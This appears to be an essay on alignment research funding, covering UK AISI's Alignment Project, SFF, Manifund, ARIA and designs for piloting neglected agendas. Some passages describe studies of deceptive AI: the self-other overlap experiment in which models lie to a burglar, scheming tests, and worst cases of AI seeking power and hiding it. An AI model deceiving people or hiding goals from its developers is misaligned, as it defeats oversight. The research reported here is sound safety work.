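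An agenda can also stay small even when its advocate keeps working on it. Steven Byrnes has worked on the same threat since 2019, and is the only person listed under brain-like AGI safety in the 2025 review. Byrnes (2026) argues in *My AGI safety research* that human intelligence relies on a learning algorithm different from language models and more powerful. Researchers who disagree have little reason to join him, and experiments on current language models are unlikely to settle the disagreement. The agenda has not attracted many people, even though respondents to AE Studio's survey mentioned it as neglected and promising for newcomers.

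### Whether funders can recognise good work

The largest agendas may have won funding because they are the best, or because they are the easiest to judge. Sceptics point out that alignment has no agreed measure of success, and some of AE Studio's survey respondents complained that the community has no objective measures of research impact and no reliable way to correct its mistakes. The reviewers who map the field warned in 2024 that "activity is not the same as progress" and declined to comment on quality. Without an agreed measure of success, a grantmaker may favour projects with clear benchmarks and quick results, and judge the rest by reputation. The MATS representative who commented on AE Studio's survey thought that funders set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms.

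Others think the current balance is broadly defensible. *PSA*, a forum post, argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. One participant in the discussion considers ARC's theoretical work among the most promising and supports more investment in foundations, but thinks it would be a huge mistake to dismiss the incremental work that most people do. The surveys also broadly agree about which areas look promising, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because many respondents belong to the same community and may have learned their priorities from the same advocates.

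Much of the dispute is about how hard alignment will be. The *Shallow review* labels many agendas by the level of difficulty they are meant for. All nine of its theory agendas target a pessimistic or worst case, for example one in which AI systems seek power and hide it from their developers. Suppose an agenda is useful only in the worst case. A funder who gives that case a 40% chance would value the agenda eight times as much as a funder who gives it 5%, even if they agreed about the quality of every paper.

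Informed people do differ this much, and one has changed his mind by almost as much. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Dalrymple directs a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, one of the British bodies that fund the learning-theoretic agenda. Another researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current strategies to be enough. An agenda can therefore lose support because people no longer expect the situation it was designed for, even if it has produced no bad results.

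These disagreements make it hard to show that funders have good judgment, though they don't show that funders have bad judgment. A funder could be excellent at telling careful research from careless research and still neglect an important agenda because it misjudged how hard alignment is as a whole. Better reviewers would not correct that mistake. A funder could limit the damage by reserving some money for agendas that matter mainly if its own view is wrong.

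### Why alignment has no equivalent of the death studies

No study of alignment separates advocacy from merit as well as the studies of scientists who died early. Those deaths were mostly unrelated to how promising the scientists' work was, whereas alignment researchers usually change direction for reasons that are related to their work's prospects, such as a new kind of AI system or a dispute with an employer. Alignment has also had only a handful of prominent departures, which is far too few for a similar study. Azoulay and colleagues needed hundreds of deaths to detect a modest change in citations.

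The annual reviews also don't follow a fixed set of agendas. The reviewers split, merge and rename entries every year, and describe their classification as specific to that year. The 2025 edition's "graveyard" of inactive work has only two entries, one for a research programme on the science of evaluations and one for about half of Meta's FAIR laboratory. An agenda that lost its last supporter in 2022 would not appear there, and one that disappears from the main list may just have been renamed.

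The records indicate that staff are heavily concentrated in a few kinds of work, that most theoretical agendas are tiny, and that at least one tiny agenda is well known to funders. The histories show that an agenda can move with its advocate to a new employer or continue under colleagues. They don't show how often either happens, or how many agendas ended because nobody was left to argue for them.

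The reviewers have published their data and code, so a researcher could define each agenda by its problem and method, trace it back through older papers and posts, and count how many new people joined before and after its main advocate left. Departures for reasons unrelated to the research, such as illness or a family move, would be the most useful. Even a few carefully documented cases would be better evidence than comparing one year's list with the next.

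## How alignment funders have tried to widen the field

Several funders have noticed that most alignment effort goes to a few kinds of work, and have tried to reach people and ideas that ordinary grantmaking misses. They have made it easier for someone with an unusual idea to get money, but few of them can take up an idea that nobody has offered to pursue:

| Programme | Who chooses | Could an idea enter without someone to carry it out? |
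|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK government) | Institute staff, then expert reviewers and a board | No |
| AE Studio's ideas contest | AE Studio, with expert reviewers | Yes |
| Foresight Institute | The institute | No |
| FAR.AI | Its own researchers | Yes, if they take an interest |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several recommenders, who each influence part of the budget | Rarely |
| Manifund regranting | Individuals with their own budgets | Only if one of them recruits somebody |
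| Coefficient Giving | Its staff | Only if staff recruit a founder |
| Safeguarded AI (UK government) | A programme director | Only if it fits the director's plan |
| AI companies' fellowships | Company researchers | Yes, if a mentor proposes it |

None of these funders appears to have published a comparison of the projects it supported with similar ones it turned down. Most evidence on results comes from grant lists and from success stories the funders picked themselves.

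### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. It also published a list of topics it wanted to fund. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) says the institute deliberately chose areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates".

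Several of the 11 areas on the list come from fields that have contributed little to alignment so far, such as cryptography, computational complexity, economics and cognitive science. But the list also includes interpretability and evaluation, the two kinds of work that respondents to AE Studio's survey liked best. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, some areas have much longer entries than others mostly because the institute or its collaborators had already worked on them. Applicants could also propose work outside the list if it would help to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions, or to design systems that do not attempt them.

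Applying was fairly easy. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* asked for up to 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on the expected results and 200 on the budget. Applicants also had to list their five most relevant pieces of earlier work. Proposals had to meet all five of the institute's criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and whether the team was likely to deliver, judged partly on its track record.

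The last test favoured people who had already had a chance to do research. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) warns career changers that the institute is less likely to approve applicants who can't show successful work in the field. The lead applicant also needed an employment contract with the organisation receiving the grant, which ruled most PhD students out of that role. Independent researchers could apply, and the institute expected to pair them with an organisation that would manage the money. The institute normally paid monthly in arrears, so whoever held the grant had to cover the first costs.

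UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those.

Institute researchers called Research Sponsors reviewed the short applications. The timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the first results. Each shortlisted applicant then had about four weeks to develop a full proposal with a sponsor's help. Sponsors could not sit on the final panel, a rule meant "to avoid advocacy bias". The rule was sensible, because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal will probably want it to win. However, about 94% of the rejections came at the first stage, where the sponsors were the reviewers. If they favored familiar approaches, an independent final panel could not have corrected that.

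Applicants rejected at the first stage also received no individual feedback. They would not know whether the reviewers had found a flaw in their agenda, doubted the team or misunderstood the 500-word proposal. Other funders can't learn this either, so the about 700 rejections add little to what the field knows about those ideas.

### What the Alignment Project funded

By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection and only allowed the fund to support more of the proposals that had already passed review.

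The institute described three of the projects when it announced the awards. In one, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. Developers can build an AI system that forgets on command, which people can't do, and the economists want to know whether this offers new ways to control its behaviour. In another, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes should follow a known probability distribution. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's training methods will produce, so a more predictable method might make it easier to steer models towards safe solutions.

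These projects bring in ideas from outside the field. But they come from professors at some of the world's most prestigious universities, so the fund may have widened the range of disciplines more than the range of people.

The remaining project is Scientist AI, in which the nonprofit LawZero aims to build a system where one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The project already had a prominent advocate in LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers in the world. Bengio is also among the experts who, according to UK AISI, guide the fund's research focus. There is no evidence that his role affected the award, and the institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. The three projects may not be typical of all 60, since the institute presumably chose them partly because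 they would interest readers.

It is too early to judge the research, because the institute recommended that projects last between six months and two years, and many are still running. Each team will submit a final report, and the fund's own staff will check whether the team delivered what it promised. These checks will not show whether the fund chose well. A better test would be to follow the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not win, since reviewers had thought their first proposals good enough to develop.

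The institute has not held the second round it planned. In February 2026 the government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentioned a second round, which the institute expected to open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although the institute still expects to run other academic grants. Rejected applicants, who were welcome to revise their proposals and try again, therefore cannot do so for now.

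### A contest for ideas

In 2023 AE Studio offered small prizes for research agendas that seemed both plausible and neglected. Expert reviewers would assess the entries, and entrants did not have to be able to carry out their ideas, or even want to. The company calculated that 100 neglected agendas might have a 63% chance of including a crucial one.

This contest was the most open of the programmes described here to agendas that had no advocate. A reader could in principle have entered an idea from a forgotten paper whose author had left the field. Somebody still had to find the idea and write it up, though, and people who enter contests are often promoting their own work. A prize also brings an idea recognition but no staff to work on it. AE Studio does not appear to have published a follow-up on whether anyone carried out the winning ideas.

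AE Studio publicly discussed a reader's proposal for SociaLLM, a language model with separate components that keep track of each person in a conversation. AE Studio replied that SociaLLM might not keep up with the leading models, that the necessary data would be hard to collect, and that researchers could probably get many of the same benefits from existing models. These objections are reasonable, but they would also count against almost any new kind of model, because existing designs have already had years of investment.

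### Testing self-other overlap

AE Studio's best-known alignment result, self-other overlap, came from its own researchers rather than from the contest. It draws on empathy research, which has found that people's brains respond in partly similar ways to their own pain and to other people's. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues reasoned that an AI system might be less likely to deceive others if it represented them much as it represents itself.

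To encourage this, they write pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model and the other about someone else. They adjust the model so that its internal activity becomes more similar across each pair. This training does not directly reward honest answers, so a fall in deception would be a side effect of the greater overlap.

In 2024 the researchers tested the method on three language models. In the main scenario, a burglar named Bob asks the model which of two rooms contains the more valuable object. The prompt says that the model wants Bob to steal the cheaper one, so it has a reason to lie. The researchers counted how often the model sent Bob to the wrong room.

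| Model | Deceptive answers before training | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The smallest model did as well as before on general tasks, and the larger ones did slightly worse. These effects are large and would be valuable if they carried over to models that deceive people for reasons of their own.

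The burglar test can't show this. Suppose the training taught a model to treat questions about Bob as questions about itself. If the model wanted the valuable object, it would go to the right room, so it would now send Bob there too. Its answer would look honest even though it had only become worse at distinguishing Bob's situation from its own. To rule this out, researchers need tests in which the honest answer to another person differs from what the model would choose for itself. The prompt also gave the model its motive for lying, whereas alignment researchers worry most about models that develop a hidden goal during training.

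Another criticism is that the method could be harmful. A reader asked whether a model that learned to represent other people more like itself would also get better at understanding them, which might help it manipulate them. AE Studio replied that it was uncertain, but expected no significant gain in this ability if language models and people work differently enough inside. It also acknowledged that some approaches are neglected for a good reason.

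Self-other overlap is a good example of how a small programme can help an unfamiliar idea. Within about a year, it went from a proposal to an experiment whose results other people could criticise. But it already had an advocate in Carauleanu, who had proposed it as a project for AI Safety Camp, a programme in which volunteers form research teams, and then had an employer who was looking for this kind of idea. The method's developers also ran the tests above, so a funder would learn more from a replication by sceptics than from another success by AE Studio.

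### Hubs and incubators

The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that supports emerging technologies, has offered grants specifically for underexplored approaches to AI safety. Its latest call, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, covered science as well as safety and closed on 31 October 2026. Applicants could request any combination of money, computing power, and office space in San Francisco or Berlin.

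The office space may be the most useful part for someone with an unusual idea. Researchers who share a building learn about one another's work and can recommend it later, and the studies of early deaths suggest that support from colleagues matters a lot. However, the institute gives priority to people who will take part in person, which favours applicants who live near a hub or can afford to move. The office space also can't help an idea that no researcher is pursuing.

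FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to incubate agendas from the "long tail", the many small ideas that each get little attention. An incubator has its own researchers and engineers, so it can start work on an idea from an old paper without waiting for an application. Its staff's interests then largely determine which ideas it pursues. To judge how well this works, outsiders would need to know which ideas the incubator considered and dropped, because a list of the agendas it expanded would contain mainly successes.

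### How one enthusiast can secure a grant

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) tries to stop lukewarm majorities from deciding everything. It organises grants for donors, mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* describes a procedure designed to favour projects that "at least one recommender is excited to fund" over those that everybody likes. It works roughly as follows:

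1. A group of recommenders reads the applications.
2. For each applicant, every recommender estimates how valuable the first dollar would be, how much money would be useful at all, and how quickly the value of extra money falls in between.
3. A computer simulates how the recommenders would spend the budget if the donor gave each of them a share.
4. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates.
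5. The donor makes the final decision and can also fund projects that the process did not support.

Suppose that Ana and Ben are the only recommenders, and each has $200,000 to allocate. Three applicants could each use up to $200,000. The table shows how highly each recommender values an applicant's first and second $100,000:

| Applicant | Ana: first, second | Ben: first, second | Average: first, second |
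|---|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory | 9, 7 | 6, 5 | 7.5, 6 |
| Training course | 8, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.5, 5 |
| Unusual agenda | 0, 0 | 9, 7 | 4.5, 3.5 |

If the donor spent the $400,000 according to the averages, the laboratory and the course would get $200,000 each, and the unusual agenda would get nothing. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben take turns allocating $100,000 at a time from their own shares. Ana starts with the laboratory and Ben with the unusual agenda. Ana then chooses the course because she values its first $100,000 more than the laboratory's second. Ben gives the rest of his money to the unusual agenda, which is then fully funded even though Ana thinks it is worthless.

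Whether this is an improvement depends on who is right. The grants are worth 27 points under separate budgets and 20 under averaging by Ben's estimates, and 17 and 30 by Ana's. Averaging is the better rule if Ana and Ben are equally likely to be right about everything. Separate budgets make more sense if the more enthusiastic person usually knows something the other doesn't, or if a few outstanding successes matter more than the average result.

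The procedure gives an enthusiast more regular influence than a single decisive vote does, because each recommender has a share of the budget in every round. Recommenders also know what the others are funding, so they can leave popular applicants to their colleagues and save their own share for applicants nobody else will support. As with decisive votes, though, discussion may discourage an enthusiast from backing an applicant.

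The 2026 main round had six recommenders and an expected budget of $10 million to $20 million. Two smaller tracks had three recommenders each, and all 12 could evaluate any eligible application to the round. The fund changes its recommenders every round, so an agenda that no recommender supports one year may get support the next.

Before any of this, an applicant normally needs a Speculation Grant, a quicker award that requires approval from a person chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers. Applications without one are rarely evaluated, and more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. An unusual idea therefore normally has to impress at least one trusted insider to enter the round, and another to win. Independent researchers also need an agreement with a charity to receive the money for them.

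The Survival and Flourishing Fund can also look for projects itself. According to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, it set up an Initiative Committee in 2024 that makes grants "on its own initiative". The 2022 announcement includes some grants that were controversial among the recommenders. Comparing how such grants and the uncontroversial ones turned out several years later would help test whether enthusiasts choose well, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

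### Giving budgets to individuals

Regranting lets chosen individuals award money on their own judgment. Manifund, a charity that runs an online funding platform, has done this for AI safety since 2023. In 2025 its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*.

Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. By then the professional has already funded the best opportunities they know about, while an engineer or researcher may know a few excellent projects the professional has never heard of. The argument is strongest for the first few grants, because a regrantor who uses up their best contacts will face the same problem as the professional.

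Manifund has published a selection of its early successes:

| Recipient | Regrants | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus (how models develop during training) | $143,000 | Merged into Resolution, which won a $160 million grant |
| Neuronpedia (interpretability tools) | $2,500 | Google DeepMind and Anthropic use its tools |
| Joseph Bloom (interpretability) | $25,000 | Released a widely used software library and later joined AISI |
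| Rob Long (AI consciousness) | $7,200 | Founded an organisation that has raised over $2 million |
| WMDP (test of hazardous knowledge) | $190,000 | Became a standard test for methods that make models forget such knowledge |
| Apollo Research (tests for scheming) | $335,000 | Grew from eight people to about 40 |

Rob Long's case is the most relevant to agendas that lack an advocate. Long was a leading expert on AI consciousness with good contacts at AI companies, but he was unsure whether to even ask them for a desk and access to their models. The regrantor Joel Becker thought this was absurd and paid for five weeks of Long's time. An open call would have missed Long if he had been as hesitant to apply. But Becker could help only because he already knew about the work, and he was supporting an established expert.

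Manifund values its Timaeus grants as if they were shares in a start-up. By its calculation, the $143,000 would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund has spent on regranting altogether. The comparison gives some idea of how early the regrantors funded Timaeus. But it measures how much money Timaeus and its partners later attracted, not how much safer the research made AI, and funders can be swayed by promotion and by one another's decisions.

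Success stories also leave out the grants that failed. Manifund used an AI system to rank its past grants and presented six of the top eight. Its approach to grantmaking may well be good, since it says it expects a few successes to make up for many failures. To test that, someone would need to track all the regrants, which Manifund lists publicly, along with similar projects that sought funding but did not get it.

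An agenda without an advocate could enter the field through regranting if a regrantor came across it and persuaded someone to pursue it. The choice of regrantors therefore matters a great deal. Manifund says that many of its best regrantors have worked at AI laboratories, and it wants them to contribute some of their own money in 2026. These people understand the research well, but they may also share their colleagues' view of what is promising. Manifund has sometimes chosen less well-connected people too, and it hopes to start 20 more regrantors with $50,000 each if its donors provide enough money.

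### From a small grant to a very large one

Timaeus is now part of the largest attempt to widen alignment research. In 2026 its leaders founded a nonprofit called Resolution with Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and other members of the team that had run the Alignment Project. The founders believe that safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. Resolution plans to pursue several theoretical approaches at once, test them in experiments and use AI systems to speed up the work.

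Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million, the funder's largest AI safety grant so far and more than four times the size of the Alignment Project's first round. Resolution's founders report in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that the grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation. Of the total, $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs.

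Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, which could be more than all the theory agendas in the 2025 review had between them. Coefficient has shown it will put a lot of money into work that most of the field had found less exciting. But the work had unusually well-placed advocates. Irving had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and had led research teams at major AI companies, and Resolution lists its leaders' scientific reputations among the reasons it can attract good theorists. The case fits the idea that neglected approaches can win support quickly once someone eminent argues for them, but Coefficient may simply have judged the plan to be good.

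Resolution could help bring other neglected agendas into the field. It has a small regranting budget, invites suggestions for areas it has missed, and will give its research directors a lot of freedom. But the areas it covers will depend on which directors join, so an agenda without a senior researcher will probably have to wait for one. The founders also acknowledge that they may hire people who would otherwise have started their own organisations. They don't plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and worry that this could reduce opportunities for newcomers, who often bring new ideas.

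Coefficient has also invited applications from people it doesn't know. In early 2025 it announced about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas and asked applicants to start with a 300-word expression of interest. This made it easy for unknown researchers to apply if their ideas fit one of the areas, but Coefficient's staff chose the areas. Coefficient's 2026 call for founders, Project Tailwind, could help an agenda that lacks an advocate, but only if the staff already know about the problem.

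### One director's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives programme directors large budgets to pursue their own visions. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme grew out of the ideas of one director, David Dalrymple. He proposed that people specify mathematically what counts as safe, and that researchers build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world. A checker would then let an AI system act on a plan only if the plan came with a proof that it met the specification.

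ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams with expertise in areas such as category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and formal verification, which uses proofs to check that software behaves as intended. Few of these specialists would have won much alignment funding on their own. A director with a coherent plan could give each of them a role in it and support them whether or not a typical reviewer liked the whole approach.

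Safeguarded AI's main weakness is that it depends so much on one person's view of the problem. If a proof relies on a model that leaves out something important about the world, the proof does not guarantee safety, and every team in the programme shares that risk. Dalrymple has also become far less worried about human extinction since he designed the programme, and a programme that lasts for years can continue after some of the beliefs that justified it have changed. An outside agenda could enter the programme only if it helped with the director's plan, and would otherwise need its own director. The programme was still inviting proposals in September 2026, and no independent evaluation has compared it with spreading the same money across unrelated projects.

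### Money and mentors from AI companies

AI companies have the money and models that outside researchers need, and they tend to have similar ideas about what is worth trying. Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining AISI, argues in *Reflections on AISI* that their safety work falls within "a fairly narrow space of available strategies". He attributes this partly to groupthink and partly to companies concentrating on research that requires access to their best models. Irving has an interest in this argument, since he left AISI to start an independent organisation. But he also says he was wrong to believe, when he left DeepMind, that most of the safety work he wanted to do belonged inside companies.

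OpenAI makes a similar case for outside research. It said it funded the Alignment Project partly because the field needs work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped improving as expected. Letting AISI choose the projects meant that OpenAI could fund agendas its own researchers might have turned down.

Other company grants leave less room for unfamiliar work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models. The company suggests topics such as improving models' defensive hacking skills without improving their offensive ones, and says the list is deliberately incomplete, so researchers can propose their own ideas. But the credits are useful only for experiments on models that Tinker supports. They would do little for a theorist who needs a salary, or for someone who wants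 to build a different kind of AI system.

Fellowships also provide a salary. In Anthropic's programme, for example, company researchers suggest ideas, and fellows choose one and spend several months developing it with their guidance. This trains people well, and it lets mentors pass on neglected ideas they have long wanted to try. But a fellow whose own idea interests none of the mentors will probably end up working on something else.

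## Finding and testing agendas that have no advocate

When nobody is promoting an agenda, a funder has to notice the idea itself, get somebody to make the case for it and pay somebody to try it. Funders and researchers have tried many of these steps separately, but nobody appears to have used the whole procedure on alignment agendas.

| Part of the procedure | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|
| Collect ideas that come without a team | Yes, in AE Studio's contest |
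| Reconsider rejected work on which reviewers disagreed | Researchers have compared this with other selection rules |
| Assign one person to argue for an idea and another against it | Yes, for factual questions, but not for alignment agendas |
| Have strangers carry out an idea and judges assess it without knowing its source | Yes, for 43 small projects |
| Fix the plan before seeing any results | Yes, with AI agents |
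| Retest every agenda that passes a pilot | Only proposed |
| Assign paid advocates to agendas at random | Only proposed |

### Where to look for candidates

The easiest place for a funder to start is its own rejections. The Alignment Project turned down about 700 applications at its first stage, and someone could reread them with the applicants' permission. Disputed work probably accumulates among rejected applications. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), an analysis of 23,444 submissions, found that papers with high or borderline average scores were less likely to be accepted when reviewers disagreed about them. Low-scoring papers sometimes benefited from disagreement, because it meant at least one reviewer liked them.

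However, disagreement among reviewers is a poor guide to which rejected submissions to reconsider. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) compared several rules for choosing among submissions. Picking those with the most varied scores did about 3 percentile points better than picking those that only a minority of reviewers supported, but 4.7 points worse than picking those with the highest average scores. Neither disagreement-based rule clearly beat a lottery.

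A funder should therefore start with applications that narrowly missed being funded, and read a smaller number that reviewers disagreed about to learn their reasons. Boudreau argues that specialists at the edge of current knowledge notice different things, so their disagreements may not be noise. If one reviewer praised a method and another said it needed too much computing power, the funder can check whether the objection still holds.

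Abandoned projects are harder to find because few people announce that they have stopped. Someone could go through old editions of the annual reviews, list the agendas that have since disappeared, and ask the researchers why they left. Impact measures, which penalise an AI system for unnecessary side effects, would be a good candidate to revisit now that AI agents act on real computers.

A funder could look for methods from other sciences by describing an alignment problem to specialists who have never worked on it and asking what they would try. Language models can also suggest such methods cheaply, but they propose connecting separate lines of work much more often than human researchers do. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified a few earlier works that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, then gave nine models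 the titles and abstracts of those earlier works and asked for a new idea. Only 12% of the human papers set out mainly to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas.

Unlike the models' ideas, the human ideas had all passed peer review, so selection may explain part of the gap. Still, a funder that filled its list with AI suggestions would get many proposals to combine two existing methods, and fewer to explain a puzzling failure or find a better way to measure something. The funder could ask the models specifically for the less common kinds of proposal, or limit the share of AI suggestions on its list.

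Each candidate, whatever its origin, needs a one-page summary in the same format, covering the problem, the proposed method, what would count as progress and why nobody is working on it. The summary should leave out names. Someone then has to remove candidates that make no sense or would mainly make AI systems more dangerous.

### Paying people to argue each side

A one-page summary is too short to present a difficult idea well, so the funder can pay one person to spend a few weeks making the best case for it and another to make the best case against it, giving both the same hours and word limit. Agendas would then have an advocate even if nobody persuasive happened to like them.

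The best evidence for this comes from experiments in which the right answer was known. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about a story they had not read. They were right 84% of the time when two people who knew the story argued for opposing answers, but only 74% when one such person argued for an answer that might be wrong. When AI systems did the arguing instead, debate gave no clear benefit, partly because the systems quoted less useful evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which also used AI debaters, found that every type of judge it tested did better with debate than with a single adviser.

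A funder usually hears about an agenda from one side, like the judges with a single adviser. Hearing from both sides could help funders much less than it helped judges, because debaters can quote a story to settle a dispute, whereas nobody can look up whether an alignment agenda will work.

Assigned arguments may also be weaker than sincere ones. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* (Behavioral Scientist) that a true dissenter stimulates other people's thinking in a way that role-play does not. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people told to argue for something they did not believe produced superficial arguments. Still, Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports earlier research that found groups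 do better with an appointed critic than with expert advice that nobody challenges.

The funder should therefore hire a sincere sceptic to write the case against whenever it can find one. An agenda with no supporters has no sincere advocate at the start, but the assigned advocate may become one after a few weeks of study, which would be informative. The funder could privately ask both writers how likely they think the agenda is to pass a pilot, and pay a bonus for accuracy.

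Some assigned advocates will still be more persuasive than others. If four people independently make the case for each agenda and the funder averages the judges' ratings, the standard deviation of advocacy halves. In the model of appeal as merit plus advocacy, if advocacy initially varied as much as merit, the funder would then find 68% of the best tenth of agendas, up from 47%. Using four advocates per agenda is expensive, so it makes most sense for a shortlist.

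### A pilot without the idea's author

A well-argued idea can still fail when somebody tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this by having 43 researchers carry out ideas that were not their own. Each researcher chose preferred topics, and the organisers assigned them a random idea from within those topics. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a language model had written the other 24. The researchers could change experimental details but not the central method. They spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

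| Average overall score out of 10 | Before anyone tried the ideas | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas from human experts | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Ideas from a language model | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Reviewers scored the model's ideas higher before they were tested, but those scores then fell by about three times as much as the other group's. The difference between the two drops was too large to put down to chance, though the difference in final scores was not. Once reviewers saw results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and methods that did not work. Scores before and after testing were only weakly related in most comparisons, so a funder cannot rely on reviewers' opinions of an untested idea, whatever its source.

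These were modest ideas about how to prompt language models, and the model that generated them is now old. But the study is a useful template for pilots. Researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,700 per project before computing costs, and reviewers earned $50 per review. Researchers owned the projects they completed, and several later turned theirs into papers, so a pilot can give an idea its first advocate. Some of the 66 researchers who started dropped out, almost all for personal reasons, so a funder should recruit more people than it needs.

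A failed pilot need not harm the people who ran it. According to Vingre, most winners of the Austrian 1000 Ideas grants had no trouble publishing, even when their original hypothesis was wrong.

A pilot for impact measures might give an AI agent office tasks to do on a computer and count the changes that the tasks did not require, such as deleted files or altered settings. The funder could set the pass mark in advance at half as many unnecessary changes and at least 95% as many completed tasks, measured on tasks that nobody had used to develop the method. Another team would get the same budget for a different agenda.

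Equal budgets make pilots easier to compare but favour agendas that produce results quickly. A theoretical agenda might need a different passing standard, such as a proof of a simple special case or a definition for which the paid critic cannot find a counterexample.

### Why one pass is not enough

Most agendas that pass a first pilot will probably be bad, because there are so many more bad agendas than good ones. Suppose that 1 agenda in 100 is good, and that a pilot passes half of the good ones and a tenth of the bad ones. Of 1,000 agendas, 10 are good and 5 of those pass. But 99 of the 990 bad ones pass too, so only 5 of 104 passes, or about 1 in 21, are good. If the survivors take further independent tests with the same error rates, the numbers fall as follows:

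| Stage | Good agendas left | Bad agendas left | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one pass | 5 | 99 | 5% |
| After two passes | 2.5 | 9.9 | 20% |
| After three passes | 1.25 | 1 | 56% |

Repeating a crude test also rejects most of the good agendas, so it would be better to spend more on the second test. One that passed 80% of the good agendas and only 2% of the bad ones would leave four good and about two bad.

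The second test must also differ from the first. Suppose both use the same flawed benchmark, so half of the bad agendas that passed once pass again. If half of the good ones also pass again, the share of good agendas stays at 5% and the funder has learned nothing. A different team using a different measure is less likely to repeat the first test's errors.

A failed pilot is also weak evidence. Of the 896 agendas that fail the first test, 5 are good, so failure cuts an agenda's chance of being good from 1% to about 0.6%. The funder should publish what the team tried and why it failed, so that people do not treat one low-cost attempt as conclusive.

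If better searching, through reading and debate, raised the share of good candidates from 1% to 5%, the share of good agendas among those that pass once would rise from 5% to 21%. It would also save money on pilots, since 1,000 of them would cost €50 million at €50,000 each, the smallest grant that 1000 Ideas awards.

### AI agents as testers

AI agents could make pilots far cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of an AI agent at about $4 an hour in model usage, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. Their agents worked on ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

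The agents had to describe each method in full before training. The system locked the description so nobody could invent a justification after seeing the result. The best agent-designed methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after a test, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

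In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the harder problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They scored methods from 0, for no improvement over the weak model, to 1, for matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. But one of the agents' leading methods made no measurable difference when the team tried it at production scale.

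These results suggest that an agent could run a pilot of impact measures, given a suitable set of tasks. They give less reason to expect that agents would look beyond popular ideas. In the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery followed the same earlier approach, and 95% of those for reducing power seeking used the same family of training methods.

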